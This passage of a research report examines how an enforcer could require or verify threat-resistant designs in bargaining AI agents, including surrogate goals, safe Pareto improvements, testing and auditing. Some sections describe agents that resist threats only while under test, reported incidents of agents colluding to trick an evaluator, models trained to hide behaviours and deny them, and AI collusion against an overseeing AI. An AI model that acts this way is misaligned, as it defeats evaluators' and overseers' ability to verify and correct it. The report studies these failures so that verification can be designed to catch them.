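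An outsider can sometimes compare games without predicting how the agents will play them. The paper describes three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra option that is strictly dominated, and the second is the same game without that option, so the agents should play both alike. The third has the same structure as the second, but every payoff *x* becomes 2*x* + 4, so 0 becomes 4 and 1 becomes 6. Each outcome of the first game therefore corresponds to a better one in the third, and the outsider should choose the third game.

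The outsider can also rank outcomes by its own preferences instead of the agents'. One game is then a "safe improvement" on another if the outsider is sure to like its outcome at least as much as the other's. For example, suppose an enforcer bans Aliceland and Bobbesia from raising armies and does nothing else. Both commissions will demand the desert, and each country will get 1. If the enforcer cares only about preventing war, this is a safe improvement. It isn't an SPI for the countries, because one of them might otherwise have got 2. If the enforcer also requires the commissions to count a clash as −3, neither country is worse off under the rule.

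An enforcer can sometimes justify a change in incentives in the same way. In another of the paper's games, two agents get 8 each if both choose a risky action and 7 each if both choose a safe one. If they choose differently, the agent that took the risk gets 0 and the other gets 4. If the enforcer changes the payoffs to make the risky action more attractive to both, it seems reasonable to assume that an agent that would have taken the risk before will still take it. If the agents also always reach an equilibrium, they will either do what they did before or move from the safe pair of actions to the better, risky pair. With the payoffs in the paper, neither agent can end up worse off. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer question the assumption that agents always reach an equilibrium when a game has more than one.

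The paper also shows when an enforcer could find such improvements by computer. Under arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to rule them all out. Under the more natural assumptions used in these examples, a computer can quickly find all the safe improvements in a given list of games by chaining simple comparisons like those between the three versions of Chicken.

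This is consistent with the earlier result that SPIs are hard to find. In the 2022 model, the principals could give their representatives any payoffs they liked, which left an enormous number of games to search. An enforcer comparing a dozen draft rules has a much easier task. It still has to know what the agents can do under each draft and how much they value the results, and it may find that none of the drafts is a safe improvement on any other.

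## Would agents adopt these designs without a mandate?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves no agent worse off, no matter how the agents would have bargained without it, so an enforcer might expect agents to adopt one for their own benefit. In the worked example, a perfect surrogate goal cuts the principal's expected loss from 20 to 5 per threat, which is a good reason to adopt it even without a mandate. A mandate is useful only if agents would reject a design that helps them, or if the design also helps others who bear none of the burden of adopting it.

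Agents may well reject an SPI. The guarantee that nobody ends up worse off assumes that the agents' demands stay fixed, but agents choose their demands and may ask for more once conflict would do them less harm. This is a moral hazard problem, much as a driver whose insurance covers every scratch has less reason to park carefully.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three ways in which an agent could come to regret accepting an SPI, or never get the benefit:

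- The other side joins the SPI and then demands more, because a clash will do little damage.
- The other side stays out of the SPI and demands more anyway, perhaps because it expects agents that use SPIs to be soft.
- Both sides want an SPI but insist on different ones, so they fight as they would have without any.

An agent can guard against a greedy partner by joining only if the partner's demands stay the same. That condition doesn't protect the agent from an outsider, who never wanted to join.

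### The caravan and the bandits

The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík, whose objection the Center on Long-Term Risk cites in its agenda, gave an example of how making conflict less damaging can change demands. A merchant sends a caravan carrying $10 worth of goods through a forest where bandits live. Each side spends $1 on food, but bandits who leave the caravan alone have time to forage and spend nothing. The merchant then gets $9 and the bandits get $0.

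If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it concedes, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods. The two sides split the other $8, and each has $3 left after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures people on both sides, leaving each side with a payoff of −2.

Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. If it would have conceded to armed bandits, nothing gets trampled and each side ends up with 4 instead of 3. If it would have resisted them, it walks on with its 9, and the bandits lose the $1 they spent on food. Either way, both sides do better than they would have if the bandits had brought weapons.

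Now let the merchant choose the caravan's orders in advance. Kovařík assumes that the caravan is always willing to use the SPI and, for the moment, that the bandits always demand something. The merchant's payoff comes first:

| Merchant's order | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI and come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better unarmed whatever the merchant orders, because they get 4 instead of 3 if the caravan concedes and −1 instead of −2 if it resists. The merchant can work this out. Against unarmed bandits he gets 4 if the caravan concedes and 9 if it resists, so he orders it to resist. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives 9 to the merchant and −1 to the bandits. If armed robbery followed by surrender was the norm before anyone thought of the SPI, the bandits' payoff has fallen from 3 to −1.

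Targets with surrogate goals face the same temptation. A refusal no longer harms the principal, so a principal that can still influence how often its agent refuses will want more refusals.

Nobody has to plan this, because the merchant might gradually come to prefer stubborn caravan leaders now that their stubbornness no longer gets his goods destroyed. Kovařík also considers a version in which many merchants and bandit groups meet at random and the more profitable strategies spread over time. Unarmed bandits displace armed ones, and then resisting caravans displace those that concede. A commenter noted that the bandits in this version can't tell which caravans use the SPI, and agreed that using it will often bring no advantage under those conditions.

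If the bandits can earn 1 by farming, they will give up robbery rather than accept −1. The merchant then gets 9 and the bandits get 1, which most people would call a good result. The SPI was meant only to remove the harm, but here it also removed the threatener's gain, much as a refusal commitment would.

The result is much worse if the armed men provide something useful. Suppose they are rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and live on what they collect from caravans. If they leave, the merchant loses 1 by sending a caravan or gets 0 by closing the route. The merchant is again tempted not to pay. The rangers foresee this and become farmers, so the merchant closes the route. The merchant ends up with 0 and the rangers with 1, when both had 3 before. An enforcer that can't tell a protection racket from a fee for protection therefore can't tell whether the SPI will do good or harm.

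Bandits who can commit first will refuse the SPI. If the merchant sees that they are bound to come armed, he orders the caravan to concede, because that gets him 3 instead of −2. The bandits get 3 by refusing the SPI and would get −1 by accepting it. They may also refuse if they can hide their plans only partly. Suppose the merchant expects armed bandits and has ordered the caravan to concede. If the bandits secretly switched to the SPI, they would get 4 if he didn't notice and −1 if he noticed in time to change the order. The bandits do better not to switch if he has more than a one in five chance of noticing in time.

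The arrangement can work if the two sides meet repeatedly. The bandits can come unarmed as long as the caravan concedes, and go back to carrying weapons if it resists. If both sides are patient, they can then get 4 each time. The caravan concedes only because the bandits might rearm, so a strict threat ban could interfere with this SPI.

### Keeping everything else the same

Oesterheld replied that he and his co-authors had long known that an SPI works as intended only if the principals keep the rest of their behaviour the same. He agreed that their paper covered the problem only briefly, but he didn't think the condition was unrealistic. Once an agent changes its own goals, it makes all its later decisions with the new goals, so no unmodified agent remains to exploit the arrangement. An SPI that covers only one isolated encounter also leaves little room for other adjustments.

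In his example, two people send lawyers to settle a dispute, and each signs a contract to pay their lawyer according to the payoffs in the modified game, with no other payments. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about some of the losses. A client can beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring this. The merchant could do the same by cutting the caravan leader's pay as sharply when the leader refuses unarmed bandits as when there is a real fight.

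The weak point is that a client who knows which lawyers are aggressive may hire a more aggressive one because of the SPI. Oesterheld acknowledged this but doubted that clients could easily judge how aggressive a lawyer was. Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, though he thought this would matter less in one-off events.

Oesterheld's example of a real problem is closer to AI development. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes him as saying it would be a problem if he planned to let an AI manage his resources in 20 years and, until then, made many decisions differently because he knew the AI would use surrogate goals. A developer who trains a negotiating agent over many months is in this position. Each choice of training data can make the agent slightly more stubborn, and another party would struggle to prove that the developer made any of these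 choices because of the surrogate goal.

### Two tests for unchanged demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed two definitions of "unchanged". An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the demands it would have made if it had known, before choosing them, that the other side wouldn't take part.

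An agent can pass the participation independence test but fail the other one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side participates. But it chose 60% because it expected the SPI to soften any conflict. If it had known the other side would not participate, it would have demanded 50%.

Suppose the other side demands 45% and does stay out of the SPI. Added to the first side's 60%, that makes 105%, which leads to a real conflict without the SPI. If the first side had demanded 50%, the demands would have been compatible, with 5% to spare. Expecting an SPI has therefore caused the kind of conflict that SPIs are meant to make harmless.

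The merchant fails in the same way. He gives a single order, to resist, whether or not the bandits bring weapons, so he satisfies participation independence. But he would have ordered the caravan to concede if he had known they would bring weapons, which violates foreknowledge independence. Participation independence guarantees that the bandits do better by joining the SPI (−1) than by staying out (−2), but it doesn't protect them from being worse off than if nobody had heard of SPIs.

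Foreknowledge independence would protect them, but it is harder to achieve. A developer would have to decide which bargaining choices to leave to a successor that already has the surrogate goal, and keep its own knowledge of that goal from influencing the choices it makes itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether this stricter test is necessary. It reports that some SPI researchers consider the test important, but it finds the exact argument unclear and may still change both definitions.

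### When agents prefer to take part

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask when an agent would choose an SPI on its own, given its beliefs about the others. Each agent submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. The agents can still end up in conflict, because their beliefs may be wrong.

In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. One time slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a compromise slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen if each assistant insists on its favourite slot, believing that the other will probably give way.

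Renegotiation would help here, because when their plans clash, both assistants could propose the compromise slot, and each principal would get 1. An agent that adds renegotiation to its plan does at least as well as before, as long as others don't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

This proviso is one of several conditions behind the paper's results:

- The agents can read each other's programs exactly and are bound by their own.
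- They know what every outcome is worth to each of them.
- They choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.
- Each is certain that a program which won't renegotiate with it will respond just as it would have responded to its original plan.
- If two programs look equally good to an agent, it picks the one that leaves more room for agreement.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, each agent offers a set of replacements, so the agents also need to use the same rule for picking one from the overlap between their sets. They have no reason to fight over which rule to use, because an agent that dislikes the rule can adjust its set to compensate.

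An agent has to choose its set carefully. If the first assistant always accepts the compromise slot, the shared rule might pick the compromise even against opponents who would have let it have its favourite slot. So it should accept the compromise only against opponents where it would otherwise have done worse. It also shouldn't offer anything that gives the second principal more than 1, since the second assistant would then have a reason to remove the first assistant's favourite slot from its own set.

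If the agents are also certain that nobody will respond to such modest additions by becoming less generous, each weakly prefers to make them. Each is then guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example, this is 1 for each principal. Renegotiation can't guarantee more, because agents with some possible beliefs will refuse to go further.

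The guarantee would be modest in the caravan case. Once unarmed robbery is possible, the efficient outcomes include one where the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get 0, and another where each side gets 4. The merchant's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes is 4 and the bandits' is 0. Both are much better than the −2 from a fight, but the bandits could still fall from 3 to 0. The result therefore addresses the worry that agents will fail to agree on an SPI, but it doesn't settle whether the chance to use one has changed what they demand.

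The assumptions about punishment also need more support. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that an outsider has no reason to treat an agent worse for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an outsider might ignore the details of the agent's program if it thinks using them would leave it open to exploitation. It might instead rely on a crude sign, such as whether the agent uses SPIs at all, and demand more from agents that do. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the result doesn't depend on the agents committing independently, but hasn't finished checking this.

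### The justification gap

An SPI improves on a default way of bargaining, but an agent might prefer some other option to both the default and its improved version. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs.

In the worked example, a perfect surrogate goal is much better than the default. But a principal that expects fewer than one in six threats to persist would prefer a third option, a refusal commitment.

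One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves every strategy an agent might consider, so that it doesn't matter which one is the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues try this with renegotiation, which an agent can add to whatever plan it prefers. A principal that favours refusal could likewise try to combine refusal with a surrogate goal, so that the remaining threats do no harm. Threateners would then want to know whether the principal would have chosen refusal without the surrogate goal, which is what foreknowledge independence is about.

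Oesterheld has also suggested that an agent first adopt the surrogate goal and only then decide whether to make other commitments. By that point it would count a refused surrogate threat as a loss of 30, so it would have the same reasons to concede or refuse as before.

### Why timing matters

Baumann's worry about punishment is one reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any commitment to refuse threats. A second is that an agent that commits first has nothing at stake. A principal that plans to add a surrogate goal next month can order its AI to refuse every threat today, because the principal won't suffer when threateners follow through. Threateners who suspect this have little reason to accept the surrogate.

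The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it arguable, but not established, that surrogate goals work only if they come before other bargaining commitments. If this is true, a developer could unknowingly lose the chance to use them by releasing an agent with a fixed bargaining policy and planning to add a surrogate goal in a later version. By then, it would be too late to convince anyone that the policy was honest.

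The group calls such a loss "lock-out". An agent might lose the incentive to use SPIs, as in this example, or it might be unable to implement one. For instance, developers worried about misaligned AI might forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. In ordinary circumstances, the AI could ask permission to adopt a surrogate goal. But if a war between AIs killed all the humans, nobody could give permission, and the AI would have to go on fighting without a surrogate goal.

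The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and expects this to add very little risk of misalignment. The actual risk depends on how reliably the AI can tell a surrogate goal from some other change it would like to make. A developer could avoid relying on the AI's judgement by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance, or by building one in from the start.

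### What a mandate could add

Refusal commitments are the clearest case for a mandate, because one agent's refusal can protect others. When threateners can't tell which targets have committed, they stop gaining from threats only once more than two thirds of targets have done so. Below that share, each committed target loses 30 per threat and each of the others loses 20, so no target wants to be among the first to commit.

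A mandate could take the whole population past that point at once, but it would also have to keep the population there. Once threats stop, a target gains nothing from its own commitment and might quietly drop it. If enough targets do this, threats will return. If threateners can see who is committed, each target has a stronger reason of its own to commit, and a mandate would mainly protect agents that are slow to do so.

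This argument doesn't apply to surrogate goals. The threatener still gains 4 from a target with a surrogate goal, so the goal doesn't protect other targets. It may even hurt them slightly, since Baumann thinks a surrogate goal may need to come with extra vulnerability to threats, which would let threateners extract more. The main reason to require surrogate goals would be to protect people other than the principal, such as bystanders whom a default threat would harm and whose interests the principal underweights.

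Surrogate goals raise a different problem, which agents can't solve individually. A threatener has to know what each target's surrogate goal is and what it would take to threaten it. If every developer invents its own surrogate goal, threateners may not bother to find out. A common standard would help, but agents can often agree on one without compulsion when they all benefit. An enforcer could publish a recommended surrogate goal and a shared rule for choosing between SPIs, and let agents adopt them voluntarily.

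A mandate would make more difference when agents prefer different SPIs. An agent that expects to meet the same partner many times might reject an SPI that would benefit it, hoping for a better offer later. A mandate could prevent this by requiring everyone to use the same SPI. But the enforcer would then decide how the agents share the benefits, and those that did worse under its choice would have reason to object.

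A mandate would also have to cover more than the presence of a surrogate goal. In the caravan example, requiring both sides to use the SPI would produce the result that hurts the bandits. To get 4 for each side, the enforcer would have to require the merchant to give the orders he would have given to a caravan facing armed bandits, which in effect means making merchants pay robbers. If the enforcer instead let the merchant take advantage of the SPI, bandits who expected this and could commit first would keep their weapons.

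The argument from irreversible mistakes supports a more limited rule. An early AI might make a crude commitment that binds its successors, or pass on a view about decision theory that leads them to reject SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that agents with such mistaken views will automatically correct them. An enforcer could require developers to keep SPIs possible, for example by reviewing permanent commitments before an agent makes them. The group plans to ask AI companies for something similar. It wants them to preserve the option where that takes few resources, and isn't asking for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

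Requiring a particular design now could itself be an irreversible mistake. For example, an algorithm in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper has a flaw. Making its fallback offer conditional seems to fix the flaw, but nobody has yet confirmed that the proof still works with that change. If an enforcer had required every agent to use the published version, they would all have the flaw.

Others expect capable agents to adopt SPIs on their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that this is likely, but still sees value in preparing because it isn't certain and the conflicts could be very destructive. Even if agents would eventually adopt an SPI, they might do so only after the first serious conflict. Kovařík suspects that people already use something equivalent to SPIs in most situations where they can. He also thinks that AIs may benefit more from them than people do, because AIs can make more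 credible commitments and be more transparent to each other.

One researcher who has spent a lot of time formalising SPIs has some sympathy for the more sweeping view that capable agents will find SPIs or something better if people solve the basic problems of decision theory and game theory for AI, and that adding SPIs by hand is hopeless if they don't. If so, a mandate would be useless either way. But the researcher thinks this argument has too many gaps to rely on, since SPIs may depend on subtle features of an agent's design that developers would overlook if they didn't understand SPIs well. Capable agents also can't undo a binding commitment that a less capable predecessor made for them, so even if the view is right about later agents, it gives an enforcer no reason to ignore the commitments developers let earlier ones make.

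## Which rule is easier to verify?

A single violation of a threat ban is easier to prove than compliance with a design rule, because the ban requires proof of one past event, while the design rule requires proof of how an agent will behave in every future encounter. But the ban can be enforced only if somebody reports the threat. Under a design rule, the enforcer doesn't have to wait for a report, because it can keep an agent off the market until the developer supplies evidence that the agent resists threats.

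### What the enforcer has to prove

To punish a threatener, the enforcer must show that a particular agent made a threat and that the threatened harm would have left the target below the agreed baseline. A transcript from the target proves little, because the target could have written both sides of it. If convicted threateners have to return what they extorted, some targets will have a reason to invent threats. Digital signatures would help, since only the holder of a secret key can sign a message with it. But a signature doesn't show who holds the key, and a threatener can create a new identity for each threat.

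Some threats need no message. If agents can read each other's source code, a threatener can adopt a program that does harm unless the target pays, and let the target find it. The enforcer then has to prove what the program would have done if the target had paid. It has the same problem if it sees only the harm, because an agent that floods a rival's servers after failed negotiations may have had another reason for doing so.

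Under a design rule, the enforcer needs evidence on three points:

- how the agent would respond to the threats it might face
- that the agent now in use is the one the enforcer examined, and that no update has changed its responses
- that no subagent, side instruction or separate account undoes the design

An agent that always refuses to give in to threats could pass a negotiation to a subagent that pays, or the principal could pay from another account. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions subagents bound to auditable instructions as one way for AIs to make credible commitments. To rely on this, an auditor would have to check every subagent with access to something a threatener might want. Examining whatever controls the money may be simpler. An inspector can check a bank's time lock without knowing anything about the clerks, and could do the same with payment software that can't release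 funds before a set time. Such software would also delay legitimate payments.

Only the enforcer has to be convinced that someone broke a ban. Threateners must expect punishment, but they don't need to see the evidence in each case. A threat-resistant design protects the principal only if threateners also believe the agent has it, and some of them may be outside the enforcer's reach and have no reason to trust its certificates. Weak proof is more dangerous for a refusal commitment than for a surrogate goal. If threateners doubt a refusal commitment, the target in the worked example loses 30 per threat instead of an average of 20, whereas if they doubt a surrogate goal, the principal is no worse off than without one.

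### Testing for refusal

The most direct test is to threaten the agent repeatedly and count its concessions. In the worked example, making a threat is not worthwhile if the agent concedes less than one time in six. An agent that concedes exactly one time in six has a (5/6)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent trials without conceding. This chance is 5.4% for 16 trials and 4.5% for 17, so 17 trials without a concession show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in six.

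The number of trials rises with the demand, because a threatener that stands to gain more can tolerate more refusals. If carrying out the threat always costs 2, the enforcer needs:

| Demand | Concession rate at which threats start to pay | Trials needed without a concession |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | 17 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 152 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

An agent that concedes one time in ten meets the requirement in the first row but has only a 17% chance of passing the test, so developers would aim for agents that almost never concede. The enforcer also has to count failed attempts, because a developer who can keep resubmitting an agent that concedes one time in six has a 60% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

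A surrogate goal is harder to test because the agent should sometimes concede. The enforcer has to compare two rates of concession, which takes thousands of trials of each threat if the difference is small.

Running 15,000 trials on a computer is easier than writing 15,000 different, realistic threats. Oesterheld and colleagues tested their models on 101 scenarios. An enforcer could run each one 150 times and get more than 15,000 answers, but it wouldn't learn how an agent responds to kinds of threat that weren't among the 101.

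The calculation also assumes that the test threats are a fair sample of the real ones, but threateners choose what to threaten. Suppose an agent concedes only to threats against hospitals, and these make up one in 100,000 of the test threats. The enforcer has an 86% chance of missing this weakness in 15,000 trials, but a threatener that finds it will threaten only hospitals.

### Agents that can recognise a test

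*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit on testing. It models agents as programs. Before acting, each program may receive the other's complete code, its answers to some test questions, or nothing.

Suppose each owner can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently in the real encounter. Neither side can then reward or punish what the other's program will do, because it can't observe the difference. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if nobody randomises, the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game in which the players learn nothing about each other.

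A developer could exploit this by submitting an agent that resists threats during tests and gives in elsewhere. If threateners suspected this, they would ignore the test results, however many trials the agent had passed. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, testing works only if the agent can't tell test inputs from real ones.

An agent may also learn to recognise tests even if its developer didn't intend it to. The paper cites reports from 2026 on incidents involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others. If agents can share what they learn about a test, the enforcer can't treat its trials as independent.

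The enforcer could test agents already in use by making surprise threats against them. It would need an exemption from any threat ban, and it would have to return whatever the agents conceded. A harmless test also couldn't imitate the most frightening threateners, who do some damage first to prove they are serious, so an agent that conceded only after such damage would pass.

### A goal that leaves no trace

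Watching an agent's ordinary conduct is even less useful for checking a surrogate goal. Observers infer an agent's values largely from its behavior. For example, an agent that often takes trouble to avoid death probably cares about survival. But a surrogate goal should ideally have no effect on ordinary conduct, and Baumann points out that this makes it hard to believe in. The less it interferes, the less evidence threateners have that it exists, so they believe in the original goal and threaten that instead.

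Suppose a threatener thinks the surrogate goal has a 50% chance of being real, and that a bluffing agent would ignore every surrogate threat. Watching the agent for a year doesn't change this estimate, because an honest agent and a bluffer behave alike until someone threatens them. The threatener expects a surrogate threat to succeed 25% of the time. Even if it had to burn nothing to carry out the threat, it would gain only 2.5 on average, compared with 4 from a default threat. Unless the threatener is more than 80% sure that the goal is real, the surrogate threat can't be more attractive, however little it has to burn.

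Baumann considers letting the agent spend some resources on the surrogate goal to show that it cares. In the worked example, this wouldn't distinguish honest principals from bluffers if only one threat were expected. Being believed by threateners would cut an honest principal's expected loss from 20 to 5 and a bluffer's from 20 to 0, because the bluffer's agent never concedes. A bluffer would therefore spend at least as much as an honest principal to be believed. Over many threats, its agent's record of refusals would reveal the bluff.

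Baumann would prefer to build advanced AI systems whose goals, including surrogate goals, are transparent to everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering a similar approach to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An agent that joins an SPI may want proof that the other side isn't making higher demands as a result. In the formal work on renegotiation, each agent can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to a different program. The Center wants to find out whether a developer could instead give its AI a surrogate goal and leave all the bargaining to the AI. Others would then only have to verify the AI's present goal.

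### Promises that an observer can check

Some SPIs don't require looking inside an agent. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. They think being able to check this way is close to necessary for outside enforcement, because a court or other enforcer can punish a broken promise only if it can detect the breach.

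One such commitment is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. In the paper's example, Alice is a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in a contract. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is worse for both than a more flexible one. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept the flexible contract. With the paper's payoffs, each then gets 1 more than before, whatever they demand in the rest of the negotiation. Anyone who reads the contract can check whether Alice kept her promise.

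A refusal commitment is also a promise not to take an action, though it isn't an SPI because it makes the threatener worse off. An enforcer that knows about a threat can check whether the target paid, but it would miss secret payments.

The second kind of commitment uses a token game. Two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can claim its share by announcing it or by using its navy. Under the agreement, each country instead writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their choices at once. A jointly observed lottery then decides what they must do. The seaway is worth more undivided, and the lottery can award all of it to one country, so the total value the two countries receive is higher on average.

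| Choices | Payoffs without tokens | Average payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *x* has become 0.6*x* + 2, so the two games have the same structure and the countries should play them the same way. Observers can check the papers, the lottery and what each country does next without knowing how either government made its choice. But if both write "navy", the lottery gives them a 50% chance of a real war. If they could always avoid the war, writing "navy" would become more attractive and the countries might choose differently.

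In the third kind, the players reveal what they would have done by default and commit to a different action that depends on what they revealed. This works if, for example, everyone knows that a player was going to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call it a strong assumption that players can prove their defaults. An AI developer might leave a copy of its original agent with the enforcer, which would run it to find the default. But a developer that expected this could make the original agent more aggressive.

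The paper also proves how hard it is to find or check these arrangements:

- Deciding whether a given disarmament is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Nobody knows a method that is quick in every case.
- Deciding whether any disarmament would be an SPI is NP-complete, even if only one of two players disarms.
- A computer can quickly decide whether a token game with lotteries would work. With two players, it can't work if two or more different default payoffs are already efficient, meaning that neither side can gain without the other losing.
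- If all players can prove their defaults, an SPI exists whenever at least one possible default outcome is inefficient. If only one player can make the commitment, deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

The result on token games implies that they can't make the threat in the worked example harmless. The threatener and target each get 0 if there is no threat. If the target concedes, the threatener gets 10 and the target gets −10. Both outcomes are efficient, so a token game has to leave them unchanged. Since it can only stretch or shift each player's payoffs, keeping two of a player's payoffs the same keeps the rest the same, including the target's loss of 30 after a refusal.

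The third kind of commitment could remove the harm, for instance by having the threatener burn 2 whenever it would otherwise have done the harm, but both sides would have to prove what they would have done. A surrogate goal could also work, because the agent then bargains with payoffs that differ from its principal's. Both approaches require evidence about how an agent decides or would have decided.

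### Reading an agent's code

If an agent is a short program, others can sometimes prove what it will do. Game theorists study this with programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner can gain by submitting a different program.

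One such program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It can't be exploited because the proof system proves only true statements. Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by showing that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, no matter how long they search for proofs, so CupodBot gets the worst payoff.

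The choice between the two rules is loosely a choice about who bears the burden of proof. Under a ban, somebody must prove that an agent made a threat before it can be penalized, whereas a threat-resistance requirement lets the enforcer withhold approval until the developer proves that the agent complies.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. An enforcer could in principle require a similar proof for a refusal commitment written in a few lines of code. But if the agent uses a language model to decide which messages are threats, the proof would cover only what happens after that decision.

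Language models can also read other agents' programs, with some errors. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had hidden the programs' descriptive names, and 84% when they had also scrambled all other names in the code. Models made more mistakes with programs that used chance, and an agent that occasionally concedes would have to use chance.

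Newer models may do better, but even this accuracy could be useful. If threateners misread a refusing program 12% of the time and made threats only then, the target's average loss in the worked example would fall from 20 to 3.6. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also told some agents to mislead their opponents through their code. These agents tried feints but didn't do substantially better than their opponents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise uses language models as approximate interpreters of another agent's code, because exact program equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice.

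If an agent's code is published, a threatener can privately test millions of threats on a complete copy until one works. Greater transparency may also help agents work together against the enforcer. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. They treat this cooperation as a model of collusion, for example between an AI and another AI that should be overseeing it. An enforcer might therefore prefer to inspect the code privately and publish only a certificate, if threateners would trust the certificate.

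### Searching a model for hidden exceptions

An agent built on a language model stores most of its behaviour in billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, so inspectors have to look for signs of hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues measured how well an AI investigator does this. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

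The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many different text openings for the target model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal workings did worse than the best tool, and one meant to push the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

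Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. It did much worse with models that had learned from example conversations, especially those trained more strongly not to confess. A developer that wanted to hide an exception to a refusal commitment could choose the training method that makes the exception hardest for inspectors to find.

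An enforcer would have some advantages over this investigator. It would know what kind of behaviour to look for, could demand the training data, and could use a stronger model. But it would need stronger proof than one correct guess out of ten. The chat-based investigation worked best for behaviours that often appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. A surrogate goal or a secret willingness to pay would appear only when somebody makes the right threat.

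### Confirming which agent is running

Even a perfect inspection applies only to the version the enforcer inspected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem and divides verification into four parts. Inspectors check that the declared models produced the declared outputs and that these models pass the required tests. They also account for all computing in known data centres and look for hidden data centres.

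The authors propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work. Some chip security features are already common, but the authors expect determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't yet feasible, but think physical inspections of data centres can often replace them.

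These methods could help with either rule. If a chip keeps a trustworthy record of which model produced which output, the enforcer can check that a developer hasn't replaced an approved agent and can trace a threatening message to the model that wrote it. But Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A threatener or a single agent bargaining for a small company could run on far less computing power.

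For now, the evidence is most convincing for simple mechanisms, such as a lock on payments, and for conduct that outsiders can see. It is much weaker for a surrogate goal in a language model.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Who must be convinced | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ban | A particular agent threatened harm below the agreed baseline | The enforcer | Make threats in secret or under an untraceable identity |
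| Design rule: refusal commitment | The agent almost never concedes, and nobody else pays on its behalf | The enforcer and threateners | Refuse in tests, then pay through a subagent or another account |
| Design rule: surrogate goal | The agent concedes equally often to surrogate and default threats | The enforcer and threateners | Announce the goal but ignore surrogate threats |
| Design rule: SPI with visible commitments | The players did what they had promised | The enforcer and the other players | Break the promise out of sight or lie about the default |

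## Which rule leaves more freedom?

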